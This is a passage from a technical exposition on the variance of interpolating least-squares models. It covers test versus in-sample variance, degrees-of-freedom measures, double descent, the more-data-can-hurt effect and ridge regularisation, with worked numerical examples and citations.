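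Curth and colleagues derive the same fact from the weights that a model puts on the training labels. The minimum-norm prediction at x is a weighted sum of these labels, with weights xᵀX⁺, and its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. For any interpolator whose weights do not depend on the labels, the prediction at training input i must put weight 1 on its own label and 0 on every other. No labels are averaged there, so the variance is σ² for every such interpolator.

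Therefore, σ²r/n is useful as a cap on the variance, but we cannot use it to identify a good interpolator. For the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the minimum-norm prediction at (1, 0, 0) is (2y₁ − y₂)/3, with variance 5σ²/9. Adding 100y₁ times the null-space vector (1, 1, −1) to the solution gives another interpolator. Both interpolators have in-sample variance σ², but the second has variance of about 10,134σ² at (1, 0, 0).

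Familiar methods of curve fitting also differ, though by much less. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* considers splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces, passing exactly through 21 equally spaced points. All have 21 classical degrees of freedom, but the paper's own measure of complexity, which accounts for new inputs, rises from 0.833 times the number of points for straight-line pieces to 1.618 times for pieces of degree 11.

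Patil and colleagues call the classical answer of n degrees of freedom "trivial" for this reason. They point out that an interpolator's error on new inputs can approach the best possible as n grows, even though its in-sample error stays σ² above the best possible. The in-sample formula therefore removes one reason to expect poor predictions when p is large, that variance grows in proportion to p, but it does not explain why some interpolators predict well.

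### Random starting parameters

In the full version of Proposition 1, Neal and colleagues draw the starting vector θ₀ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/p for each parameter. Training then ends at X⁺y + P⊥θ₀, where P⊥ = I − X⁺X is the projection onto the null space. The start is independent of the label noise, so the two variances add:

Var(xᵀθ̂) = (1/p)‖P⊥x‖² + σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁺x.

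The first term is the variance of xᵀP⊥θ₀. It is zero at any training input x, because x lies in the row space and so P⊥x = 0. The in-sample variance is therefore σ²r/n whether or not the initialisation θ₀ is random.

At new inputs the term usually does not vanish. Suppose that the entries of x are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1. The average of ‖P⊥x‖² is then the dimension of the null space, p − r, so the average of the initialisation term is

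(p − r)/p = 1 − r/p.

With r = 100, the initialisation term 1 − r/p is 0.5 for 200 parameters, 0.9 for 1,000 and 0.99 for 10,000. Before training, the prediction xᵀθ₀ has an average variance of 1. Training removes the fraction r/p of it, which shrinks as the model grows. For inputs of this kind, the initialisation term therefore grows with p, although it never exceeds 1. Neal and colleagues, by contrast, say that the total variance at a fixed x "does not grow with the number of parameters". The initialisation term also does not depend on the noise level, so if σ² is 0.01, a term of 0.99 is 99 times the largest possible in-sample variance.

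The paper also proves that the variance from initialisation vanishes as p grows for certain models that learn only within a subspace of the parameters, but the theorem does not cover this case. It bounds the variance by a constant times L²/p, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the prediction, the most the prediction can change per unit step in the parameters. The bound goes to zero only if L grows more slowly than √p. In a linear model, L is the length of x, which is about √p when the entries have variance 1. If the inputs keep a fixed length as p grows, the variance from initialisation is at most ‖x‖²/p and does vanish.

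Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, found the same fraction in an earlier analysis of linear models. They call the null space a "frozen subspace", since no learning occurs in it. Their inputs have length about 1, but their starting parameters have a fixed variance, which they write as (σ_w⁰)², instead of one that shrinks with p. The true parameters are also random, with variance σ_w². For p > n, well-regularised training and little label noise, the error on new inputs is approximately

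[(σ_w⁰)² + σ_w²](1 − n/p) + σ².

When r = n, the part containing (σ_w⁰)² is the initialisation variance, which decreases with smaller initial parameters. The part containing σ_w² comes from the component of the true parameters in the null space. With more examples than parameters, there is no frozen subspace, and Advani and Saxe find that the error in the same low-noise limit no longer depends on the size of the initial parameters.

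Halving the scale of the starting parameters divides the initialisation term by four, and averaging the predictions of k models trained from independent starting parameters divides it by k. Starting at zero removes the term at every input, leaving only the label-noise term σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁺x.

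## Why equal rank does not mean equal variance on new inputs

The label-noise variance σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁺x has an average of σ²r/n over the training inputs, where r is the rank of the data matrix X and n is the number of examples. Its average over new inputs also depends on the singular values of X and the distribution of those inputs. Two data sets with the same rank and number of examples can therefore have very different test variances.

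### The variance on new inputs

Suppose that new inputs have mean zero and covariance Σ, so that the average of xxᵀ is Σ. The trace step from the earlier derivations then gives the test variance:

σ² tr[(XᵀX)⁺Σ] = (σ²/n) tr(Σ̂⁺Σ).

The equality holds because XᵀX = nΣ̂. Hastie and colleagues state this formula as a standard result. It holds for any rank, n and p. If the inputs do not have mean zero, the average of xxᵀ replaces Σ.

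The singular value decomposition splits the test variance into r terms:

σ² (v₁ᵀΣv₁/s₁² + … + v_rᵀΣv_r/s_r²).

Each numerator v_kᵀΣv_k is the average squared component of a new input along the row-space direction v_k. Each denominator comes from the pseudoinverse, which divides the noise along u_k by s_k to get the parameter error along v_k. The rank is the number of terms, but the size of each term depends on the singular values and on Σ.

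Replacing Σ with Σ̂ gives the rank formula. The average squared component of the training inputs along v_k is s_k²/n, so each of the r terms becomes σ²/n and their sum is σ²r/n. The rank formula therefore gives the variance for test inputs that have the same average squared component along each v_k as the training inputs. In general, the test variance is σ²/n times a sum of r ratios, where each ratio is the average squared component of new inputs along v_k divided by that of the training inputs.

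These ratios are usually close to 1 when there are many more examples than features. For 20 Gaussian features and 2,000 examples, the average test variance is about 1% above σ²r/n.

With more features than examples, the ratios can all be far from 1. Take 100 examples with 10,000 independent features of variance 1. New inputs have variance 1 along any direction, but the squared singular values average about 10,000, so the training inputs have an average squared component of about 100 along each v_k. Each ratio is therefore about 0.01, and the test variance is about 0.01σ², although the in-sample variance is σ². A new input is nearly perpendicular to all 100 training inputs, so the fitted noise and signal both have little effect on its prediction, which makes the variance small but the bias large.

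### Two data sets of rank 2

A small example shows the effect of the singular values. Suppose there are three features with Σ = I, and compare two training sets of two examples each:

| | Perpendicular inputs | Nearly parallel inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of X | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) |
| Rank | 2 | 2 |
| Squared singular values | 1 and 1 | about 2.005 and 0.005 |
| Minimum-norm solution | (y₁, y₂, 0) | (y₁, 10(y₂ − y₁), 0) |
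| In-sample variance | σ² | σ² |
| Test variance | 2σ² | 201σ² |

When Σ = I, the test variance is the sum of the variances of the fitted parameters. For the perpendicular inputs, this is σ² + σ² = 2σ². For the nearly parallel inputs, the second feature changes by only 0.1, so estimating its effect means multiplying the difference between two noisy labels by 10. This gives the second parameter a variance of 200σ².

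This error does not appear in the in-sample variance, because the second feature is 0 at one training input and 0.1 at the other. At the training input (1, 0.1, 0), the prediction is y₁ + 0.1 × 10(y₂ − y₁), which equals y₂. At the new input (0, 1, 0), the prediction is 10(y₂ − y₁), which includes the full error.

A small singular value raises the test variance only if new inputs vary along its direction. If the second feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the population instead of 1, the test variance for the nearly parallel inputs is σ² + 0.01 × 200σ² = 3σ².

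Large differences also occur with random inputs. Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, study Gaussian inputs with twice as many features as examples, where half the features have variance ρ₁ and half have variance ρ₂. The rank is n with probability one, whatever the two variances are. They compare the minimum-norm solution with the interpolator of lowest test variance, which minimises θᵀΣθ instead of ‖θ‖² and so requires knowledge of Σ. As n grows, the test variance of the lowest-variance interpolator approaches σ², while that of the minimum-norm solution approaches

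(σ²/2)(√(ρ₁/ρ₂) + √(ρ₂/ρ₁)).

The paper prints this with an extra σ², which cannot be right, because the two interpolators are the same when ρ₁ = ρ₂ and so both must have variance σ². If one half of the features has 100 times the variance of the other, the minimum-norm solution has a test variance of about 5σ², and if the factor is 10,000, about 50σ². The variance grows because, as the weak features shrink, the solution has to fit the n labels almost entirely with the n strong features, and a random n-by-n matrix tends to have some very small singular values.

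The lowest-variance interpolator can be less accurate than the minimum-norm solution. Oravkin and Rebeschini also hold the weak features at variance 1 and let ρ₁ grow. The lowest-variance interpolator's error grows in proportion to ρ₁ because of its bias, while the minimum-norm solution's error grows only in proportion to √ρ₁.

### What rank still determines

The claim that rank governs the variance holds exactly for the average over the training inputs, but only partly for new inputs. The test variance has r terms, and r cannot exceed n, so a model with 10,000 parameters and 100 examples has at most 100 terms. The null-space directions contribute nothing. The parameter count does not appear in the formula, so extra parameters can change the test variance only by changing the singular values, the row space or Σ. Extrapolating σ²p/n past p = n is therefore as unjustified for new inputs as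 for training inputs.

Rank also sets a minimum on the test variance if the total squared length of the training inputs, L, is known. The squared singular values add up to L, so for a given rank r, the sum of the terms 1/s_k² is smallest when all the singular values are equal. With Σ = I, the test variance is therefore at least σ²r²/L. The perpendicular inputs, with r = 2 and L = 2, attain this minimum of 2σ². For the nearly parallel inputs, the minimum is 1.99σ² and the actual variance is 201σ².

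The test variance has no corresponding maximum, because the smallest nonzero singular value can be arbitrarily close to zero at any rank. A lower rank also does not imply a lower test variance. If both training inputs are (0.1, 0, 0), the rank is 1 and the in-sample variance is σ²/2. The only nonzero squared singular value is 0.02, so with Σ = I the test variance is 50σ², compared with 2σ² for the perpendicular inputs of rank 2.

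### Why classical degrees of freedom stay at n

Classical degrees of freedom measure complexity using the covariance between each training label and its own prediction. For the minimum-norm solution they equal the rank r, so, like the rank formula, they do not determine the variance on new inputs.

The definition comes from a question about training error. Fresh labels at the training inputs are harder to predict than the labels used for fitting, and the expected gap between the two errors is called the optimism. Let yᵢ* be a fresh label at xᵢ, and expand both squared errors. The terms in yᵢ² and yᵢ*² cancel on average, as does the squared prediction. What remains is

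E[(yᵢ* − f̂(xᵢ))²] − E[(yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))²] = 2 Cov(yᵢ, f̂(xᵢ)),

because the fresh label has the same mean as the old one but is independent of the fit. Averaging over the examples gives an optimism of 2σ²/n times the degrees of freedom. This holds for any method of fitting, linear or not.

If the model interpolates, each prediction f̂(xᵢ) equals yᵢ, so its covariance with yᵢ is σ². The n covariances add up to nσ², and dividing by σ² gives every interpolator n degrees of freedom. This is correct as a measure of in-sample optimism, since all interpolators have the same error on fresh labels at the training inputs. Patil and colleagues accept the classical measure for that purpose but object to using it as a general measure of complexity, because it gives the same value to an interpolator that is smooth between the training inputs and one that fluctuates wildly.

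### Degrees of freedom for new inputs

Two later definitions replace the in-sample optimism with the gap between the error on new inputs and the training error. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* covers methods whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. It keeps the classical conversion, in which the optimism is 2σ²/n times the degrees of freedom, but leaves out the part of the optimism that comes from bias. The result is

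predictive df = classical df + (n/2σ²)(test variance − in-sample variance).

If the test inputs are draws from the training inputs, the two variances are equal and the predictive and classical measures agree. For the minimum-norm solution, substituting the two variance formulas gives

predictive df = ½[r + tr(Σ̂⁺Σ)].

This is the average of the rank, which determines the in-sample variance, and the trace, which determines the test variance. It is (2 + 4)/2 = 3 for the perpendicular inputs and (2 + 402)/2 = 202 for the nearly parallel inputs, while the classical measure is 2 for both.

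Patil and colleagues use a comparison instead. They note that classical degrees of freedom can be read as the number of features in an ordinary regression with the same in-sample optimism. For new inputs, their reference is a correctly specified least-squares regression on d Gaussian features, with d < n − 1. From the earlier formulas for its training error and test variance, its optimism is

σ²[d/n + d/(n − d − 1)].

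The random-X degrees of freedom of any other model are the value of d, possibly fractional, at which the reference regression has the same optimism as that model. The reference optimism becomes infinite as d approaches n − 1, so the measure always lies between 0 and n − 1.

The measure has two versions. The intrinsic version is computed by training and testing the model on pure noise, so it measures only the tendency to overfit. The emergent version uses the actual labels and therefore includes bias. For least squares and ridge regression, the emergent version is never smaller than the intrinsic one. Both apply to any prediction method, including random forests and the lasso (least squares with a penalty on the absolute values of the parameters), because cross-validation can estimate the optimism. The estimate also requires a value for σ², which can be hard to obtain.

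For independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the average test variance of the minimum-norm solution is σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p > n + 1. With 100 examples, the measures are then as follows:

| Features p | Classical | Predictive | Random-X (intrinsic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 76 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 545 | 90 |
| 110 | 100 | 606 | 91 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 56 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 51 | 38 |

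Both newer measures fall as features are added beyond p = n, while the classical one stays at 100. The two newer measures differ most near p = n, where the test variance is very large. The predictive measure is proportional to the optimism, so it can far exceed both n and p, whereas the random-X measure approaches n − 1. For large n, the predictive measure drops below the classical one once p exceeds 2n.

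For uncorrelated features of equal variance, *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* proves that adding a feature beyond p = n never raises the predictive measure, for any given set of training inputs. A new feature with values w adds wwᵀ to XXᵀ, which cannot lower any eigenvalue of XXᵀ. These eigenvalues are the squared singular values s_k² of X, so no term 1/s_k² can increase.

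Correlated features can break this pattern. In the paper's test of 10,000 random correlation matrices, with 20 examples and up to 100 features, the measure fell or stayed level in 98.4% of the steps beyond p = n. Patil and colleagues prove that the large-sample value of their intrinsic measure always falls as p/n rises above 1. They hold the distribution of the covariance eigenvalues fixed, but adding a feature to a data set can change that distribution.

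As p grows, the test variance for these features approaches zero, but the predictive measure approaches n/2 and the intrinsic measure approaches about 0.38n. Neither measure approaches zero because an interpolator trained on pure noise has no training error, while its error on new inputs is σ² plus the test variance. Its optimism is therefore at least σ².

Equal degrees of freedom do not imply equal test variance. The 10,000-feature model has about 38 random-X degrees of freedom, the same as a regression on 38 Gaussian features, but its test variance is 0.01σ², compared with 0.62σ² for the regression. Patil and colleagues describe their measure as mapping each overparameterised model to an equivalent underparameterised one, but the two models are equivalent only in the gap between test and training error.

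### Stored noise and expressed noise

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) makes a similar distinction using information theory. Storage is the information that a trained model contains about its training labels, given the training inputs. Anyone with an interpolator and its training inputs can recover every label by computing the predictions, so every interpolator stores all the randomness in the labels, and therefore the same amount. Real-valued labels would need infinitely many bits, but if they are rounded to a grid, the amount is finite and still equal for every interpolator.

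Expression is the information a prediction at a new input contains about the training sample. For classification, Nikolaou measures it by the entropy of that prediction across models retrained on fresh samples. The entropy is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction.

Five classifiers were compared on a simulated task with 4,096 examples, one informative feature and 16 irrelevant ones. On average, 15% of the labels were wrong. All five fit essentially every label, and each stored about 2,437 bits of label noise. A full-depth decision tree expressed 0.66 bits per prediction and had an error rate 13.1 percentage points above the best possible, while a random forest expressed 0.045 bits and had an error rate 0.5 points above it.

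For minimum-norm least squares, Nikolaou calculates the expressed information exactly, assuming full row rank and Gaussian label noise. A real-valued prediction can also carry infinite information, so he adds Gaussian measurement noise to it, with variance τ². With the training inputs fixed and a natural logarithm, the expressed information at x, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), is

½ log[1 + Var(xᵀθ̂)/τ²].

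When τ is large, this is approximately Var(xᵀθ̂)/(2τ²). Multiplying by 2τ², averaging over new inputs and letting τ grow gives Nikolaou's Proposition 20, in which the limit is σ² tr(C), with

C = (XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The cyclic property of the trace gives tr(C) = tr[Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²XΣ], and the singular value decomposition shows that Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²X = (XᵀX)⁺. Hence σ² tr(C) = (σ²/n) tr(Σ̂⁺Σ), which is the test variance. The proposition interprets the trace formula in terms of information but adds no new condition for the variance to be small. It is also narrower, since C is defined only when XXᵀ is invertible, while the trace formula holds at any rank.

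The models fitted to the two rank-2 data sets both store their labels completely. With τ = σ, a prediction at the training input (1, 0, 0) expresses half a bit in either model. At the new input (0, 1, 0), a prediction expresses half a bit if the model was fitted to the perpendicular inputs and about 3.8 bits if it was fitted to the nearly parallel ones.

Expressed noise can be estimated without test labels, which suggests a way to choose between interpolators. Nikolaou tried this for regression in 110 cases from 11 data sets with added label noise. He trained each candidate once on each half of the data and chose the one whose two sets of predictions differed least. With seven standard interpolators, the chosen model's mean squared error exceeded the best candidate's by an average of 0.0038, in units of label variance. The average excess was 0.0088 when he selected on a held-out validation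 set and 0.0018 when he used two-fold cross-validation.

With five more interpolators in the pool, the excess rose to 0.095, compared with 0.012 for two-fold cross-validation. In 107 of the 110 cases, the rule selected a method that reproduces the label at each training input but averages 25 neighbours everywhere else. On a simulated data set with a known true function, this method had the lowest variance of the 12 interpolators (0.03) but the highest squared bias (0.31).

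## Double descent: the variance peak, the second fall and the accompanying bias

In double descent, a model's test error first falls as its number of parameters grows, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal introduced the name in a 2019 paper, with examples from neural networks, decision trees, boosting and linear regression. Researchers had described the peak in particular models as early as 1989, and *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) lists several reports from 1995 onwards.

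The in-sample variance of an interpolator is σ² at every p, so the rank formula does not predict a second fall. Curth gives this as one reason the pattern surprised statisticians trained on fixed design. On new inputs the variance does change with p, and its average has an exact formula in linear regression with simple random features.

### The variance on either side of the threshold

Suppose the features are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1, so that Σ = I. The trace formula for the test variance then reduces to

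σ² (1/s₁² + … + 1/s_r²),

and we only need its average over random training inputs. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features*, calculate this for any n and p.

When p ≥ n, the sum of the terms 1/s_k² is the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner products of n Gaussian vectors, so it has a Wishart distribution, and we need the mean of its inverse.

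The ith diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the squared length of the minimum-norm solution for a particular set of labels, namely 1 at example i and 0 at every other example. That solution must be perpendicular to the other n − 1 inputs and have inner product 1 with xᵢ. If dᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to the span of the other inputs, the shortest such vector has length 1/dᵢ. The test variance is therefore

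σ² (1/d₁² + … + 1/d_n²).

The other inputs span n − 1 of the p dimensions. This leaves p − n + 1 dimensions outside their span, so dᵢ² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard Gaussians, known as a chi-squared variable with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom has mean 1/(k − 2) if k is at least 3, and an infinite mean if k is 1 or 2. Each of the n terms therefore averages 1/(p − n − 1), and the average test variance is

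σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

Below the threshold, the same argument works with the columns of X in place of the rows. There are p columns, and each has n − p + 1 dimensions outside the span of the others, which gives

σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2.

At p = n − 1, n and n + 1, the average variance is infinite. The variance for any one data set is finite with probability one, but usually very large. For 100 examples and 100 features, it is typically several hundred σ².

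With n = 100, the formulas give:

| Features p | Rank | In-sample variance | Smallest squared singular value (approx.) | Test variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.5σ² | 8.6 | 1.02σ² |
| 90 | 90 | 0.9σ² | 0.26 | 10σ² |
| 110 | 100 | σ² | 0.24 | 11.1σ² |
| 200 | 100 | σ² | 17 | 1.01σ² |
| 1,000 | 100 | σ² | 468 | 0.11σ² |

### Why the variance falls again

The rank stays at 100 from p = 100 onwards, so the sum of 1/s_k² has 100 terms from there on, and the test variance falls because the singular values grow. The fourth column of the table uses the Bai–Yin law, a theorem about large random matrices, which puts the smallest nonzero squared singular value near (√p − √n)². This value falls to almost zero as p approaches n and rises again as p grows past n. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) derives a bound on the error of gradient descent from this U-shaped curve.

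The distances dᵢ explain the growth. At p = 100, the 99 inputs other than input i span all but one dimension. Input i has a squared length of about 100, but its squared distance from that span, dᵢ², averages only 1 and is often much smaller. An error of 1 in its label moves the fitted parameters by 1/dᵢ, which is often more than 1. At p = 1,000, 901 dimensions lie outside the span, dᵢ is about 30, and the same error moves the parameters by about 0.03.

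Hastie and colleagues explain the fall in terms of the norm. With more columns in X, the minimum-norm solution can spread the same fit over more parameters, so it generally gets shorter, as if a ridge penalty were increasing. For large n and p, they find that its squared norm approaches

‖θ*‖²n/p + σ²n/(p − n).

Both terms fall as p grows. The second is the noise contribution, which equals the test variance for these features. The fall in the first means that the fitted signal shrinks too.

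### The bias

The minimum-norm solution omits the null-space part of θ*. With independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the row space is equally likely to point in any direction. It has n of the p dimensions, so on average it contains a fraction n/p of the squared length of θ*. The squared bias on new inputs is the rest,

‖θ*‖²(1 − n/p) for p ≥ n,

and it is zero below the threshold. Nakkiran divides the error differently, because he redraws the inputs as well as the noise. His squared bias is ‖θ*‖²(1 − n/p)², and the remaining ‖θ*‖²(n/p)(1 − n/p) counts as variance. The total is the same.

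Beyond the threshold, the squared bias increases with p while the variance decreases. Suppose that ‖θ*‖² = 4 and σ² = 1. For large n and p the error, measured against the true values and not against fresh noisy labels, is then:

| p/n | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.36 |
| 1.33 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
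| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.71 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

Predicting zero for every input has an error of 4. The minimum-norm solution does worse than this for p/n between 0.8 and 1.33, and its best result beyond the threshold is 3, at p/n = 2. In general, Hastie and colleagues locate this minimum at

p/n = √S/(√S − 1), where S = ‖θ*‖²/σ²,

provided S is greater than 1. If S is 1 or less, no model beyond the threshold does better than predicting zero.

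In this setting, the second fall does not lead to a good model. As p/n grows, the fitted parameters shrink towards zero and the error approaches 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the same example to caution that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better. The comparison across p is also somewhat artificial, because each p is a different problem, with the same total signal ‖θ*‖² spread over a different number of features. At p/n = 0.2, all the signal is in a few features whose coefficients can be estimated well from the data.

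Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, fitted 50 simulated training examples after corrupting between 10% and 50% of them, in some runs by adding 100 to their labels. The minimum-norm solution fits these outliers exactly, yet its error on clean test data fell again as p grew. With enough features, it predicted better than methods designed to resist outliers. The distances dᵢ may explain this. With 3,000 independent features, dᵢ is about 54, so an error of 100 in one label moves the parameters by less than 2. But only 20 features affected the labels at every p, so with independent features the bias formula implies that the model also loses nearly all of the signal. Its advantage at very large p would then come mostly from making predictions close to zero, which the outliers barely change.

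### More data can hurt

The peak depends on n as well as p, so adding examples to an overparameterised model can move it towards the threshold. With 200 features, the test variance rises from 1.01σ² at 100 examples to 21.1σ² at 190, and falls back to about 1.01σ² only at roughly 400. If ‖θ*‖² = 4 and σ² = 1, the squared bias falls from 2 to 0.2 as n goes from 100 to 190, but the total error still rises from 3.0 to 21.3. Discarding 90 of the 190 examples would therefore lower the error, although a ridge penalty would be a better remedy.

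Nakkiran calculates the effect of a single extra example x. It increases the sum of the terms 1/s_k² by

(1 + ‖(Xᵀ)⁺x‖²)/‖P⊥x‖²,

where P⊥x is the part of x outside the span of the existing inputs. For Gaussian inputs, the numerator averages 1 plus the current sum, and the reciprocal of the denominator averages 1/(p − n − 2). With 200 features, the 101st example therefore adds (1 + 1.01)/98, or about 0.02σ², to the test variance. The 191st adds (1 + 21.1)/8, or about 2.8σ².

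A new example always adds a direction to the row space. But near the threshold, most of the new input already lies in the span of the others, so the new direction has a small singular value. In a slightly rescaled version of Nakkiran's simplified data matrix, 199 perpendicular inputs in 200 dimensions each have length √200, so every singular value is about 14. Adding one Gaussian input typically creates a singular value of 0.7 or less.

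Nakkiran also simulated 1,000 features with ‖θ*‖² = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The average error over 50 trials closely followed the theoretical curve. According to the formulas, the error reaches a local minimum of 0.19 at 900 examples, becomes infinite at 1,000, and returns to 0.19 at about 1,053. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) extends the result from averages to the full distribution of the error. It uses central limit theorems to build confidence intervals for the error at different sample sizes. Under certain assumptions, these intervals confirm that a larger sample can give a larger error.

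### When the best model is beyond the threshold

In practice, people usually add features to a fixed problem, and the features they leave out may also affect the labels. A model that omits relevant features is misspecified. If the omitted features are independent of the included ones, their effect on the labels acts as additional noise. Let θ_in and θ_out be the parts of θ* for the included and omitted features. Belkin and colleagues prove that for Gaussian features the expected squared error on fresh labels is

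(‖θ_out‖² + σ²)(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p ≤ n − 2,

‖θ_in‖²(1 − n/p) + (‖θ_out‖² + σ²)(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ n + 2.

Adding a feature now also reduces the effective noise, because it moves part of the signal from θ_out to θ_in. Omitted features can produce the peak by themselves, since they keep the effective noise positive even when σ² = 0. Belkin and colleagues also find a peak in a second model, which has no label noise and uses randomly chosen Fourier components as features.

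They plot the error for 40 examples and 100 available features, with ‖θ*‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. In one version the features enter in random order. In the other, which they call "prescient", the most useful features enter first, and the squared parameters fall in proportion to 1/j². Their formulas give these errors:

| Features p | Random order | Most useful first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
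| 14 | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 3.04 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When features are added in random order, the best model uses all 100, and every model below the threshold does worse than predicting zero. Belkin and colleagues show that this happens whenever ‖θ*‖²/σ² exceeds D/(D − n − 1), where D is the number of available features. Here the bound is about 1.7 and the ratio is 25. If the analyst knows which features matter, the best model uses 14 of them and has less than a fifth of the error of the best random-order model. Belkin and colleagues therefore regard the random order as a model of problems with many weak features and no good way to choose among them.

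Hastie and colleagues obtain a similar result with an unlimited supply of features, where the omitted share of the signal falls as a power of 1 + p/n. For example, if the total signal is 5, σ² = 1 and the omitted share is 1/(1 + p/n), no model below the threshold beats predicting zero, which has an error of 5. The best model, at p/n of about 5.3, has an only slightly lower error of 4.62.

*Double Descent* (2024) argues that the phenomenon "is really about under fitting, rather than over fitting." In its example, the true curve is a polynomial of degree four, and there are few enough observations for a cubic to interpolate them. The second fall comes when the model gains the missing quartic term. This explains well why the error can end up lower than it was before the peak, but it does not explain the peak, which occurs even when θ* is zero and there is nothing to underfit.

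Hastie and colleagues also study a latent-space setting in which very large models do well. The labels depend on d hidden variables, and each observed feature is a noisy measurement of a combination of them. Each new feature therefore adds information about the same hidden variables, and the measurement noise averages out as the number of features, p, grows. In their version, every hidden variable has variance 1 and is measured equally well. If the hidden variables contribute a total variance of 1 to the labels, a fraction 1/(1 + p/d) of that variance cannot be predicted from the features because of measurement noise. With d = 20, this is about 0.02 for 1,000 features and 0.002 for 10,000.

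In this model the error falls steadily beyond the threshold and is lowest as p/n goes to infinity. The bias does not grow, as it did with independent features, because θ* lies entirely in the d directions in which the inputs vary most, and the row space includes nearly all of those directions after a modest number of examples. The bias formula ‖θ*‖²(1 − n/p) therefore depends on the signal not being aligned with the directions of highest input variance.

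### Ridge regression against interpolation

A ridge penalty removes the peak, because it limits how much small singular values can amplify the noise. For independent features of equal variance, Hastie and colleagues show that the best penalty on the squared norm is

λ = σ²p/‖θ*‖²,

which is the noise variance divided by the average squared parameter. It is positive whenever there is label noise, so the minimum-norm solution, which corresponds to λ = 0, is never the best choice here.

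In the example with ‖θ*‖² = 4 and σ² = 1, their formula gives a tuned error of 0.23 at p/n = 0.2, 1.56 at the threshold, 2.56 at p/n = 2 and 3.69 at p/n = 10, compared with 0.25, infinity, 3 and 3.71 without a penalty. Tuning greatly reduces the error near the threshold but barely changes it far away. The tuned error rises steadily with p/n, so it has neither a peak nor a second fall.

The best penalty depends on σ² and ‖θ*‖², which are usually unknown. Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training label from a model fitted to the others, gives the same limiting error as the best penalty. Nikolaou reports that in experiments on synthetic and real data, sensitivity to label noise peaked together with the test error, and a small penalty removed both peaks. Stored information about the labels is the same for every interpolator,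 so it cannot explain the shape of the test error curve.

When the model is misspecified and the features are independent, tuned ridge regression still does better than interpolation. In the examples that Hastie and colleagues plot, the ridge error is lowest near p = n, where the minimum-norm error is highest, so the best number of features is very different for the two methods.

In the latent-space model, however, the best ridge penalty approaches zero when p is much larger than n, even with noisy labels, because the measurement noise in the features already acts as a penalty. When p is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular and each has a squared length of about p, so their contribution to XXᵀ is close to p times the identity matrix. The minimum-norm formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y then behaves like ridge regression on the noiseless features with a penalty of about p,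 which is already large enough without an explicit penalty.

### What places the peak

For features like those above, the rank equals the smaller of n and p, so rank and p reach n together. We can separate their effects with 100 examples whose features are all linear combinations of 50 independent Gaussian measurements. Once 50 of these combinations are linearly independent, the rank is 50 and the model makes the same predictions as least squares on the measurements themselves. Its test variance is 1.02σ² for 60, 100 or 10,000 features, with no peak at p = 100. A peak would appear if the number of independent measurements approached 100.

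Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory*, find this in a recurrent network. They study echo state networks, which process a sequence through fixed random connections and train only a final linear layer. The features are the states of the network's units after the last input, so p is the number of units. For ridge regression on fixed features, they show that the variance approaches

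σ²α/(1 − α),

where α depends on the spectrum of the features and on the penalty. As the penalty goes to zero, α approaches r/n as long as the rank r is below n. The variance is then σ²r/(n − r), the large-sample form of the classical result with r in place of p, and it diverges as r approaches n.

If the network is linear, the influence of each past input on the state decays exponentially with its age, so the features have a low effective rank however many units there are. In the experiments, the error showed no peak as the number of units passed the number of examples, whereas random projections of the same inputs gave a clear peak. But the smallest singular values disappear only because of finite precision or a small penalty. The influence of old inputs never reaches zero, so in exact arithmetic with no penalty, the corresponding directions would still count towards the rank.

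### Several peaks

Different examples may also vary in different features. For instance, two hospitals might each contribute 50 patients but record separate sets of measurements, with zeros entered for whatever they did not record. The regression then splits into two smaller ones, each with its own threshold at 50 features. If two-thirds of the features belong to the first hospital and one-third to the second, the first regression reaches its threshold at p = 75 and the second at p = 150. For Gaussian features and new patients drawn equally from both hospitals, the test variance is:

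| Total features p | First hospital | Second hospital | Rank | Test variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0.47σ² |
| 75 | 50 | 25 | 75 | infinite |
| 99 | 66 | 33 | 83 | 2.7σ² |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 100 | infinite |
| 300 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.68σ² |

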